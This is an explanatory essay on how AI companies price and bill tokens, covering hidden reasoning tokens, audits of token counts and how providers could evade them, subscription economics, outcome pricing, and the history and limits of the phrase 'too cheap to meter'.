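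Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. They proved that a provider has no incentive to misreport how it split text into tokens only if the price depends on the characters in the text, since splitting a word differently doesn't change its characters. To keep its average profit margin, a provider would multiply its token price by the average number of tokens per character. Its margin would then vary between answers. It would earn less on text that needs many tokens per character, including text in some non-European languages, unless it charged more for those characters.

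Charging by the character would work well for visible text, which the customer can count, but it would help little with hidden reasoning, where the provider could misreport characters as easily as tokens.

### Tokens the customer cannot see

Hidden reasoning can make up most of a bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that reasoning tokens "are not visible" through its developer service but count as output. In the paper's example, a model produced 2,624 reasoning tokens and 326 answer tokens, so the customer could read about a ninth of the billed output. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one.

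Even a trivial task can produce many tokens. One model in *Two Emojis of Difference* used an average of about 295 tokens to produce fewer than three emojis.

Providers have reasons other than padding bills to hide a model's reasoning. Competitors could use it to train similar models, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it may contain private information. Customers usually get a summary instead, which they can't use to check the token count.

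The best evidence on how often providers overcharge concerns resellers, which offer several companies' models through one account. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent the same test questions to ten resellers and to OpenAI directly, using the older model GPT-4o. The bills from OpenAI and eight of the resellers matched published prices exactly. The other two resellers overcharged by 7.6% and 62.8%.

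A reseller may bill accurately but supply a different model from the one it advertised. One reseller charged correctly for GPT-4o, but Lin and colleagues' classifier identified GPT-5 as the source of only 13% of the answers the reseller sold under that name, compared with 97% of those that came directly from OpenAI. Seven of the ten resellers also reported no cached tokens in the GPT-4o billing test, while OpenAI treated almost half the input as cached.

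Lin and colleagues' result is reassuring about OpenAI's arithmetic, but the test couldn't cover hidden reasoning, the part of the bill that is hardest to check, because GPT-4o doesn't produce any. The studies of inflated counts simulated dishonest providers, so they show that a provider could cheat, not that OpenAI or Anthropic has done so. A large company that cheated would risk lawsuits, lost customers and employees reporting the fraud.

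### Proposed audits, and how they fail

Researchers have proposed several ways for an outside auditor to check token counts without seeing everything the provider wants to keep secret.

In Sun and colleagues' system, CoIn, the provider turns its hidden reasoning into numerical fingerprints and commits to them with a cryptographic code, so that it can't change them later. The auditor then checks that a sample of the tokens belongs to the committed set and fits the meaning of the surrounding reasoning and the answer. The system caught up to 94.7% of inflated counts. When only 10% of the tokens were forged, it caught 40.1%, so a provider that cheated modestly would go undetected more often than not on any one request.

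*Predictive Auditing* describes a simpler approach, in which a second model uses the question and answer to estimate how much reasoning the task should have needed, then flags reported amounts that differ too much from the estimate.

A third method, from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), tests for the "Damascus" trick. The auditor has access to the model's probabilities for each token. For every answer, the auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that text, and subtracts this from the number reported to get a difference, E. The auditor keeps a running score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each answer by 1 + λE, where λ is a small number that sets how strongly each answer counts. An honest provider's differences tend to cancel out, but overreporting tokens raises the score. The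 auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20, which keeps the chance of wrongly flagging an honest provider below 5%. In experiments, the method caught cheating within about 70 answers.

*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested all three methods against a provider that knew how the audits worked, and the provider evaded every one. Against CoIn, it inflated the hidden token count by 1,469% on average without detection, enough to raise an accurate $100 bill to about $1,569. The inflation reached 247% against the predictive audit. Against the statistical test it was about 51%, even though the customer could read all the reasoning.

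Hoque and colleagues trace the failures to a shared cause, the auditor's reliance on evidence from the company being audited. For example, CoIn can establish that a provider committed to some plausible reasoning, but not that the model produced it while answering the question. Better statistics won't fix this, because the auditor needs evidence that the provider doesn't control, such as a record from tamper-resistant hardware, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a rerun by a third party.

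*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that the provider prove its work on a small sample of requests chosen by an auditor. Each proof takes hundreds of times as long as the original computation, but the auditor would select fewer than one request in 100,000. The provider's systems slowed by less than 1%.

Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, deal with longer chains, in which a customer's agent buys from a reseller that buys from a provider. Even if every receipt is genuine, the reseller could bill one call twice and leave out another. In their system, both parties to each handover sign a record of it, and the auditor matches every call that a provider accepted to exactly one charge. The provider also has to back up its token count with protected hardware or a cryptographic proof. The basic version with signed receipts added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing to each request,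 and the auditor rejected all 1,600 test attacks by the researchers. Outside attackers may do better, as they did against CoIn. Providers would also have to agree to take part, which dishonest providers have the least reason to do.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) notes that a provider can raise a bill even when it counts tokens correctly. It can quietly add an instruction such as "think as many steps as you can", which makes the model write extra tokens. Electricity customers face less of this risk because they choose their own appliances. A company that sells AI by the token also supplies the model that uses the tokens, and it earns more if that model is inefficient.

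### How the law tests electricity meters

Electricity customers rely less on the seller's word than AI customers do. The meter is usually in or near the home, where the customer can read it, and an inspector can test it against a reference instrument. American state regulators commonly require household meters to be accurate to within about 2%, and customers who doubt theirs can ask for a test. In Britain, a meter may read at most 2.5% too high or 3.5% too low.

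The 11.2% overcharge in Artola Velasco and colleagues' experiment would fail either standard, and so would both resellers that Lin and colleagues caught. The 1.8% overcharge would pass both.

Token billing has no comparable system of legal tolerances and official tests. The closest legal power that *Auditing Pay-Per-Token* cites is in the European Union's AI Act, which lets authorities demand the source code of "high-risk" AI systems once other checks have proved insufficient. Legislators intended that power to protect safety and rights, not to verify bills.

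A law on token meters would have to work differently from one on electricity meters, because inspectors would have no meter to test on the customer's premises. They would need access to the counting software in the provider's data centers, or to proofs like those *IMMACULATE* and Du and colleagues propose. For visible text, the law could also standardize the unit by requiring a price per character.

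Until then, the customer's most practical check is to give two providers the same job and compare the total cost and the quality of the results. This also accounts for differences in tokenizers and for needlessly long reasoning, which a token count alone would not show. The comparison is easier for a business that runs thousands of similar jobs than for a person who asks a single question.

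## Whether every AI company ends up selling tokens

At the summit, Altman forecast that the business of every model provider would "look like selling tokens". Loosely interpreted, the forecast is almost certain to come true, since any company that runs language models produces tokens and needs income to pay for them. A stricter interpretation is that customers will pay by the token. Large businesses mostly do so already, but most individuals pay a flat monthly fee or nothing.

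### Where the money comes from

Anthropic's accounts give the clearest picture, because the company had to publish them in order to offer shares to the public. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they consume. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, gives the split for the first nine months as $26.3 billion from consumption and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Total revenue for the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Subtracting the first half from the nine months gives the split for that quarter:

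| Period in 2026 | Total revenue | Usage-based | Subscriptions | Usage-based share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | $16.3 billion | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 80% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $13.2 billion | $3.7 billion | 78% |

Usage-based sales in one quarter matched those of the whole first half, but subscriptions grew slightly faster. One reason is that Anthropic cut its prices, which by its own estimate lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to Sacra. Even if all $600 million came out of usage-based sales, adding it back would raise their share only to about 79%. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expected Anthropic's subscriptions to disappear. These figures don't support that prediction, though two periods are too few to establish a trend.

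Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000, produced 74% of Anthropic's revenue over twelve months, while some 40 million smaller customers produced the rest. That is about $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one. Altman's description of AI sold on a meter fits the large customers much better than the small ones.

Many business contracts combine a flat fee with a meter. Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan starts at $20 a month per employee, plus all usage at its developer prices. The flat fee resembles the standing charge on an electricity bill. Employees who don't write code cost their companies less than $75 a month on average, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

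Anthropic's customers can leave easily, unlike most households with only one electricity supplier. Kahn points out that many contracts let customers reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice. Anthropic still owes its suppliers for computing power if customers leave, so it has been offering cheaper tokens to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. At the end of September it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had earned in the previous three months.

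OpenAI's revenue mix is harder to establish because in October the company was still private, preparing its own share sale, and didn't have to publish a breakdown. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, report that subscriptions make up a larger share of revenue at OpenAI than at Anthropic. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that estimates AI companies' costs and sales. If they are right, Altman's forecast fits Anthropic's business better than OpenAI's.

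### Advertising and bundling

Altman mentioned at the summit that OpenAI sells advertising. The company has tested ads in ChatGPT's free tier and in Go, its low-cost subscription. According to Sacra, Anthropic responded with a Super Bowl campaign promising to keep Claude free of ads. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising business in the filing.

Unlike an electric company, an AI company that sells ads doesn't have to charge customers for what they use. Someone on ChatGPT's free tier pays nothing whether they ask one question or fifty, and OpenAI earns money from the ads it shows rather than the tokens it produces. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, that could become a large business.

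Ads suit conversations better than agents, though, so advertising can pay for much casual use without paying for the work that consumes the most tokens. A short chat with OpenAI's smallest model costs about a tenth of a cent at developer prices, which an advertiser might well pay to appear beside the answer. The 100-call agent task described earlier costs $5.83 on GPT-6.2 Astra even with caching, and nobody is watching the screen while the agent works.

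Google has another way to avoid a separate bill. Sacra notes that it can build its Gemini models into Search, Chrome, Android phones and its Workspace office software. Google also runs the models on chips it designed, which may make each answer cheaper. When Gemini writes a summary at the top of a search page, the user pays nothing and Google can recover the cost from advertisers. Companies that buy office software may likewise get AI as a feature of software they already pay for.

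Google also sells access to Gemini through its cloud business, so part of the company fits Altman's forecast. But bundling AI with other products is a serious counterexample to his claim about "every" provider. A company that profits from search or office software, unlike one that sells little besides AI, can treat AI as a cost of keeping its customers and may never need to charge most of them by use.

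### Why flat fees fail when agents run for hours

A gym can charge a flat fee because people who rarely come pay for those who come every day, and even the most frequent visitors can use it for only so long. Chatbots once had a similar limit, since a person can type and read only so much. But an agent can work all night, and one subscriber can run several at once. At Astra's developer prices, $20 buys about 227 short chats but only three of the 100-call agent tasks.

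Cheaper tokens have not solved the problem, because customers' use has risen faster than the cost per token has fallen, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison recounts checking in May how much he had used two $100 coding plans, one from each company. In 30 days he had used tokens that would have cost $2,180 at developer prices, and he considered himself only a moderately heavy user.

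In June, SemiAnalysis tested how much usage the plans allow. It bought them and ran long coding jobs until it had used up each weekly allowance. TechSpot reported that a $200 plan could provide about $8,000 of usage a month at Anthropic's developer prices, or $14,000 at OpenAI's.

Those figures don't mean that OpenAI lost $13,800 on such a customer, because developer prices include a profit. dshr (2026) cautions that these prices don't show what the tokens cost to produce. To estimate a loss, SemiAnalysis assumed that both companies keep 75% of what developers pay after the cost of serving them, according to posts reproduced by PulseAugur. On that assumption, tokens with a list price of $100 cost $25 to produce. Anthropic would break even on its cheaper plans if subscribers used about 20% of their allowance on average, and OpenAI would at 11.4%. If the profit on developer sales is smaller,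 both companies would start losing money at lower levels of use.

### What $200 bought in October

SemiAnalysis ran a more careful test in the autumn. Providers show subscribers a gauge from 0 to 100% instead of a count of tokens. To work out what the gauge measured, Megalaa and colleagues repeatedly sent requests made up mostly of one kind of token, such as output or cached input, and watched how far the gauge moved. They found that a plan has no single value, because each model uses up the allowance at its own rate and those rates don't match the developer prices.

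Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that for agent work, $200 plans from Anthropic and OpenAI bought similar amounts of each company's most advanced model. Anthropic's plan bought about $2,485 of Claude Fable 5.1 at developer prices before the subscriber reached a limit that restricted that model to half the plan. OpenAI's plan bought about $2,897 of GPT-6 Astra. With the cheaper models that both companies recommend for everyday work, Anthropic's plan bought about five times as much use of Opus 5.5 as OpenAI's plan did of GPT-6.1 Sol.

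OpenAI had just halved the number of tokens in the plan. But the gap between these amounts and the June figures doesn't show the size of any price rise, because the models, their prices and the testing method had also changed.

Under SemiAnalysis's assumption of a 75% margin, a few heavy users can make a flat fee unprofitable. A subscriber who used the whole Astra allowance would cost OpenAI about $724 to serve and pay $200, a loss of $524. One who used a tenth of it would cost $72 and leave $128. OpenAI would need just over four such light users to cover one heavy user. If light users leave because they would pay less on a meter, the average cost of serving the remaining subscribers rises.

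Megalaa and colleagues estimated that subscriptions brought in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but could take up more than 40% of the compute it uses for inference. If so, Anthropic earned six times as much from compute serving metered customers as from the same amount serving subscribers. Anthropic's filing later put subscriptions at 21% of revenue, which would lower that ratio to about two and a half. Subscribers look less profitable on either figure, though the 40% is also an estimate, and Megalaa's team may have counted fewer plans as subscriptions than Anthropic does.

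Despite this, neither company can easily drop its plans while the other keeps them. SemiAnalysis describes the subsidy as a form of marketing. OpenAI often reset subscribers' limits early, which helped its coding agent, Codex, gain users, and Anthropic repeatedly withdrew cuts to its own plans after complaints. However, the subsidy has become more expensive. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing power rented at short notice, which Rijo reports is much more expensive than capacity it reserves years ahead. The company may also be selling subscribers discounted tokens that it could have sold at full price.

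### From flat fees to allowances

In April Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans to run heavy agent programs made by other companies, according to Parekh. By May, enterprise customers of both Anthropic and OpenAI were paying developer prices, Willison wrote. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 at twice the price of its Opus model, subscribers could use it for only two weeks before they had to pay for what they used.

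Around the time of its autumn developer conference, OpenAI halved the tokens that new customers got for $200 a month and let existing subscribers keep the old limits until 29 October. It also added a $500 plan, which offered only about 21% more use of Astra than the $200 plan had before the cut.

After the change, OpenAI's $100, $200 and $500 plans all gave the same number of tokens per dollar, as Anthropic's plans already did. Tokens still cost far less on these plans than at developer prices, but the price of each level now rises in proportion to the tokens it includes, like a meter that sells tokens in large blocks. Unused tokens expire, unlike prepaid electricity.

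Other companies have gone further. By October, subscribers to GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, had a monthly allowance, from which the company deducted their usage at developer prices. Cursor, a rival coding program, worked the same way. TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) collected complaints from both companies' users. One Copilot subscriber reported that two requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting had used up the month's allowance and almost $8 more. A Cursor customer on a $200 plan said "exactly one small task" had used about 21% of the month's quota.

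These examples show why the new plans annoy customers who thought they had bought a subscription. The monthly fee is fixed, but customers still have to track their usage and can be billed extra. The examples don't show what a typical subscriber gets, because people with complaints post more than others.

Some changes have instead favored subscribers. By October, Anthropic's plans once again included Fable, in a newer version, within the limit that SemiAnalysis measured. When Anthropic made Opus cheaper for developers, it also raised subscribers' Opus limits, by about 20% on its Max plans and 50% on Pro. Companies are moving heavy use onto meters while competing to keep ordinary subscribers, which makes AI pricing more like mobile phone plans than household electricity.

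### Paying for finished work

Metered customers also complain about cost. In June, Altman said it had become the second most common concern he heard from customers, although it had never come up before, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman admits AI token costs are becoming 'a huge issue'* quotes him describing the typical complaint as "My company spent my entire 2026 budget in Q1". He also expected the next step to be "constant running proactive AI", which would use tokens without being prompted.

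In July, Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, suggested another alternative to selling tokens. In *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*, Chang (2026) reports that Taylor predicted corporate technology departments would focus within 12 months on particular uses of AI and on paying for outcomes. Taylor has an interest in the idea because he co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents and promotes this kind of pricing.

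许's *AI将转向“按结果付费”？*, a Chinese report of the same interview, has a headline about the token model being overturned within a year. Taylor's argument in the article is more modest. He expected other companies to take over managing tokens, and gave two examples. Ramp, which makes software for company finances, had introduced a tool for tracking token spending, and Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, had begun managing token use for its clients.

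If Taylor is right, a lawyer using Harvey may never think about tokens, but Harvey still has to buy them from a model provider. The provider could sell as many tokens as before, to fewer and more expert buyers. That would fit Altman's forecast, which was about model providers, not everyone who builds products on their models.

But OpenAI itself has started to sell outcomes. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that OpenAI let some major customers choose to pay only when its AI completed a task, such as handling a support request. Salesforce and other software companies were trying similar arrangements.

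A seller that charges only for successes has to set a price that also covers its failures. If each attempt costs $1 to run and four in five succeed, the seller must charge at least $1.25 per success to break even. Every wasted token reduces the seller's profit, so it has a reason to make the model efficient.

The difficulty with charging for results is agreeing on what counts as success. Support requests are good candidates because many are similar and both sides can check whether the customer came back with the same problem. Even then, the seller would be tempted to count a customer who gave up as one it had helped. Research reports and business plans are harder because the buyer may not know for years whether the advice was good.

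Charging for work also changes who benefits when AI becomes cheaper. The venture capital firm a16z advises AI application companies to sell credits for completed work, partly because they may then keep some of the savings when the underlying models become cheaper. The seller also bears the risk of setting the wrong price. Clay, a16z's example, found that it had mispriced credits for one group of customers in 2022 and then served them at a loss for years.

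### "Token pricing is fake"

Altman returned to the subject on 29 October, in an interview with John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026) gives the last part of the interview, from 49:27, the heading "Token pricing is fake". *山姆·奥特曼最新访谈* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese account of the interview, reports that Altman strongly disliked billing by the token, and that OpenAI had planned to charge one total price for each task instead, starting with its next generation of models.

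Customers objected strongly. Huxiu paraphrased them as saying that they wanted certainty and would rather keep paying by the token, even if padded token counts made the work more expensive, than accept a price set by a method they couldn't see.

A fixed price tells customers what a job will cost, which a token price doesn't, but they can't easily judge whether that price is fair because tasks have no standard size. A customer quoted $500 can't tell whether the job needs $400 of computing or $40, or whether a competitor got the same work for half as much. Token pricing gives customers a published price that applies to everyone and a token count they can question, although only the provider can fully check the count.

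In March, Altman presented selling tokens as the future of the whole industry. By October he wanted OpenAI to stop billing by the token, and its customers had resisted. He had changed his mind about the unit of billing, but this doesn't affect his other prediction, that people would buy intelligence on a meter, because a company that buys ten tasks at a set price each still pays for the amount it uses. The customers' resistance is also evidence against a quick move to the outcome pricing Taylor predicted, though paying only for success might bother them less than paying a fixed price for an attempt.

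Altman's dislike of the token is consistent with how he described OpenAI's own use of AI in the same interview. He said the company does not rank employees by how many tokens they use, and that heavy use counts against someone seeking promotion unless the work justifies it. A token count measures how much computing a job took but does not measure the value of the result.

OpenAI's mathematical research shows how hard it would be to price a large task in advance. Altman told Collison that one proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, took roughly $10 million of computing. OpenAI did not know at the start how many agents to use or how long each should run. Altman expected the company to be able to reproduce the proof within a year for a hundredth of the cost, which would make a fixed price based on the original attempt about a hundred times too high.

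He also described a way to cap the bill while still charging by the token. A customer can tell an agent to do the best it can with $10,000 of computing, and Altman says it will understand and keep to the limit. The customer then knows the maximum cost, but has no guarantee that the agent will finish the job before the money runs out.

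## What "too cheap to meter" means and whether prices are heading there

At the BlackRock summit, Altman said his goal was intelligence "too cheap to meter", a phrase he borrowed from a 1954 forecast about atomic power. Customers would worry less about their bills if he reached it. However, a large fall in price and the end of metering can each happen without the other.

### A forecast about atomic power

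Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, coined the phrase in a speech to an association of science writers in New York on 16 September 1954, according to Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*. He said the next generation could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter" at home. He also forecast an end to great famines, fast and safe travel under the sea, and much longer lives. He had warned the audience that a serious government body should not make predictions, and that he was making these as a private person.

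Strauss did not say what would generate the electricity, and people have argued about it since. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history of the phrase by Thomas Wellock of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, quotes an industry leader who complained in 2003 that the words had "plagued" nuclear power from its early days. The industry leader argued that Strauss had meant fusion, which joins light atoms, and not fission, which splits heavy atoms and powers every commercial reactor. A trade group had made the fullest case for this in 1980, pointing out that the government's fusion program was still secret in 1954, so Strauss could not have named it.

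Wellock found no trace of fusion in Strauss's papers, and the notes Strauss's staff prepared for the speech were about reactors. A few days later, radio reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an old name for fission reactors. He repeated the forecast and said the day might be "close at hand". When he was free to discuss fusion, in August 1955, he called it a very distant prospect. The evidence clearly indicates that he meant fission, though most of the industry never shared his optimism.

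Electric companies disliked the slogan from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. The rest paid for fixed costs such as plants and wires, which free fuel would not reduce. The trade magazine *Electrical World* wrote that in the meantime utilities would welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one".

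Electricity did not become free because its fixed costs are high, but utilities could have recovered those costs with a flat monthly fee. They kept the meter because careless use is still expensive. If every household ran its air conditioning with the windows open, utilities would have to build more plants and lines to meet peak demand, and nuclear plants are among the most expensive to build.

AI has a similar cost structure. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) cites estimates that a model uses between 0.0001 and 0.002 watt-hours of energy per output token. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a million tokens would use 1 to 20 cents' worth of electricity. OpenAI charges $40 for a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra and 50 cents from its smallest model, GPT-6 Luna. Even if the estimates are several times too low for the largest models, free electricity would barely change the price of Astra. *Capital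 Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from Microsoft, attributes a large share of the cost of running AI to the chips, which the owner has to pay off before they become obsolete.

### How Altman has used the phrase

Altman had used the slogan long before the summit. In July 2024 he announced GPT-4o mini, a small model, on X with the words "towards intelligence too cheap to meter". It cost 15 cents per million input tokens and 60 cents per million output tokens. More than two years later, OpenAI's small model Luna costs 10 cents and 50 cents. Customers get much more for their money because Luna is far more capable, but the price per token has fallen by only a third for input and a sixth for output.

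In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that intelligence too cheap to meter was "well within grasp". He also predicted that the cost of intelligence would eventually come close to the cost of electricity. At that price, AI would be very cheap by today's standards, but people still pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

In Rev's transcript of the BlackRock summit, Altman describes the goal less as a particular price than as making AI something "the future generation doesn't think about", with as many geniuses available to everyone as they need. A seller could achieve that while still billing by use. Charging a phone takes about a dollar's worth of electricity a year, and almost nobody thinks about it, even though the electricity is metered.

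On this reading, the slogan is compatible with Altman's remark about buying intelligence on a meter. The two are also compatible if they apply to different jobs. Just before he mentioned the meter, Altman imagined a model spending billions of dollars on a single problem, which no company would do for a flat fee. ChatGPT's free tier already gives away short conversations, while businesses pay for heavy use. But the two conflict if people are to "just use it for everything", as Altman also said, because an agent working all day for every person on earth would need an enormous amount of computing, and someone would have to meter it.

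### When a seller drops the meter

A meter prevents waste, but it also requires the seller to measure use, send bills and settle disputes. It also makes customers hold back, even when an answer is worth more to them than it costs to provide. Suppose an answer is worth five cents to a student and costs the company one cent. If the price is eight cents, she won't ask the question, though both would have gained at a price between one and five cents.

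Suppose M is the cost of measuring and billing, V is what the extra use would be worth to customers if they paid nothing for each use, and C is the cost of serving that extra use. Dropping the meter makes sense when:

M + V > C

The seller can take a share of the gain by charging a flat fee. For AI, M is small because the provider's computers count tokens anyway, so the decision depends mostly on how C compares with V.

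A short chat with a small model is already too cheap to meter, but a long agent task is still far too expensive for that. Someone who asks Luna 300 short questions a month would use about 33 cents' worth of tokens at developer prices. An American seller typically pays around 30 cents plus a few percent to process a card payment, so the fee would take nearly all of a 33-cent bill. If the same person asked 300 more questions because they were free, the company would lose another 33 cents at most. On Astra, the extra questions would cost $26.40. Three hundred more of the 100-call agent tasks described earlier would cost about $1,750, even with caching.

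US telephone companies made the same distinction for decades. They commonly charged a flat monthly fee for local calls and billed long-distance calls by the minute. An extra local call used lines and exchanges the company had already built, and outside the busiest hours it cost almost nothing to connect. Most home broadband is unmetered for the same reason, since the main expense is laying the cable to the house, which costs the same however much the household downloads. American households still often pay $50 or more a month, because the fee has to cover the cost of the network. An AI company could likewise stop counting tokens and charge everyone $100 a month.

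Something sold for a fixed charge can also become metered later. In the 1954 radio interview, Strauss compared the electricity he predicted to water, which he said was already "too cheap to be metered". Many American homes then paid a fixed charge for water. New York City began installing meters in most of its homes only in the late 1980s, when it was trying to reduce waste. By 2026 Altman could name water, alongside electricity, as an obvious example of something people buy on a meter. AI subscriptions have also moved from nearly unlimited use to measured allowances.

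### How fast prices are falling

As evidence, Altman said at the summit that the cost of solving a hard problem had fallen roughly 1,000-fold between o1 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 about 18 months before the summit, so the fall works out to about 100-fold a year. The figure may be selective, because Altman did not name the problem or say whether it was typical, and he introduced the figure by remarking that people cite "whatever amazing statistic they like".

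The research group Epoch AI measured the trend more systematically by tracking the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that this cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, dates the start of that rate to 2023. The cost is measured per question, so it includes the extra tokens that reasoning models produce.

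In Roodman and Bye's example, a model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The price fell 725-fold, so Altman's 1,000-fold figure is believable for a well-chosen problem. At Epoch's average rate, the price would fall about 47-fold in 18 months.

Other researchers have measured prices in different ways. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, looked at the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) applied a method like Epoch's to prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and also tracked the cost of running the best model at the time. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu,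 2026) built an index from 21,024 posted prices. Like the indexes statisticians use for computers, it separates price changes from product improvements.

| What the estimate follows | Source | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| One hard problem, from o1 to GPT-5.4 | Altman | falls about 100-fold |
| Cost of running a broad set of tests | MIRI | falls about 73-fold |
| Cheapest way to reach a given score | Roodman and Bye | falls 13-fold |
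| Cheapest way to reach a given score, 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | falls 5- to 10-fold |
| List price per token, adjusted for ability | Zhu | falls about 40% |
| Average list price per token, not adjusted | Zhu | rises about 7% |
| Best model available at the time | Gundlach and colleagues | rises 3- to 18-fold |

These results mostly apply to different buyers. Someone who needs a fixed level of ability, and switches to the cheapest adequate model every few months, gets something like Epoch's 13-fold fall. A business that stays with one model saves little, because Zhu found that the list price of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. The savings come from new models, which cost about as much per token as the old ones but can do more. A buyer who always wants the best model pays more each year.

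Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, and the data did not establish a decline in the price of a completed task. The second result is weak evidence against Epoch, because Zhu had to apply token counts measured in the summer of 2026 to all the earlier months. The list prices also leave out discounts for caching and large contracts. Gundlach and colleagues had so few prices for software repair that they could not rule out no decline there either. This gap matters because programming is one of the main things businesses buy AI for.

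Prices also fall more slowly as an ability gets older. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a given score drops 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest the first company to reach a score can charge extra until rivals catch up. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to about half their price within two quarters, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the highest scores on the science exam fell 31-fold a year, and the price of the lowest scores only 1.7-fold. The abilities closest to being too cheap to meter are thus the ones whose prices are now falling most slowly.

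Mira, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, argued that finishing real work also takes retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. This seems right, and the cost of answering an exam question includes almost none of that extra work. Another reader, Nils Lehr, asked how much of the decline came from investors covering the companies' losses. A subsidy can hold prices below cost, but it would have to keep growing to make them fall year after year. Subsidies also don't easily explain the prices of open-weight models, because many companies compete to run them at close to cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest of these models still fell more than fourfold a year, mostly because of better software and model design.

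OpenAI's recent models show how fast the cost per task can fall, and how much the size of the drop depends on the starting point. Artificial Analysis runs the Intelligence Index, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found in November that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra was then less than three months old. Much of the drop had come within Astra's first month, when Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) reported $0.72 per task for GPT-6.1 Sol, against $3.26 for Astra.

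But Astra had been expensive to begin with. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for it as for GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported the same overall score for both models. By the end of September, Artificial Analysis placed Astra six points ahead, which suggests that it had changed its tests. By the first scores, OpenAI had charged more for the same ability, though by the later ones Astra was a better model. The saving in November also depends on the task, since GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower on programming than the version it replaced.

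### Why bills rise while prices fall

A bill rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls:

New bill ÷ old bill = growth in use ÷ fall in price

A company might run 10,000 tasks a month at $1 each, for a monthly bill of $10,000. If the price falls 13-fold, to 7.7 cents, and the company's use grows 30-fold, to 300,000 tasks, the bill more than doubles, to about $23,000. At that lower price, the bill would fall only if use grew less than 13-fold.

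Roodman and Bye include electricity in their comparison because its price fell for most of a century up to 1973, though far more slowly than the price of AI. Households responded by buying refrigerators, washing machines and air conditioners, and utilities kept metering their electricity. *Photons = Tokens* argues that AI behaves like coal in the Jevons paradox, and that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market by more than tenfold. It says that after DeepSeek cut prices in January 2025, companies began using AI for work that had been too expensive, such as live speech translation and bulk document processing.

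Figures Altman gave in June allow a rough check. He said monthly use by OpenAI's heaviest user had grown from 100,000 tokens to about 100 billion in six and a half years, according to Tom's Hardware. That million-fold increase is about 8.4-fold a year. If prices fell 13-fold a year for everyone, even the heaviest user's bill would shrink by about a third annually. Growth in use is therefore only part of the explanation, and the rest is that most customers do not get the 13-fold fall.

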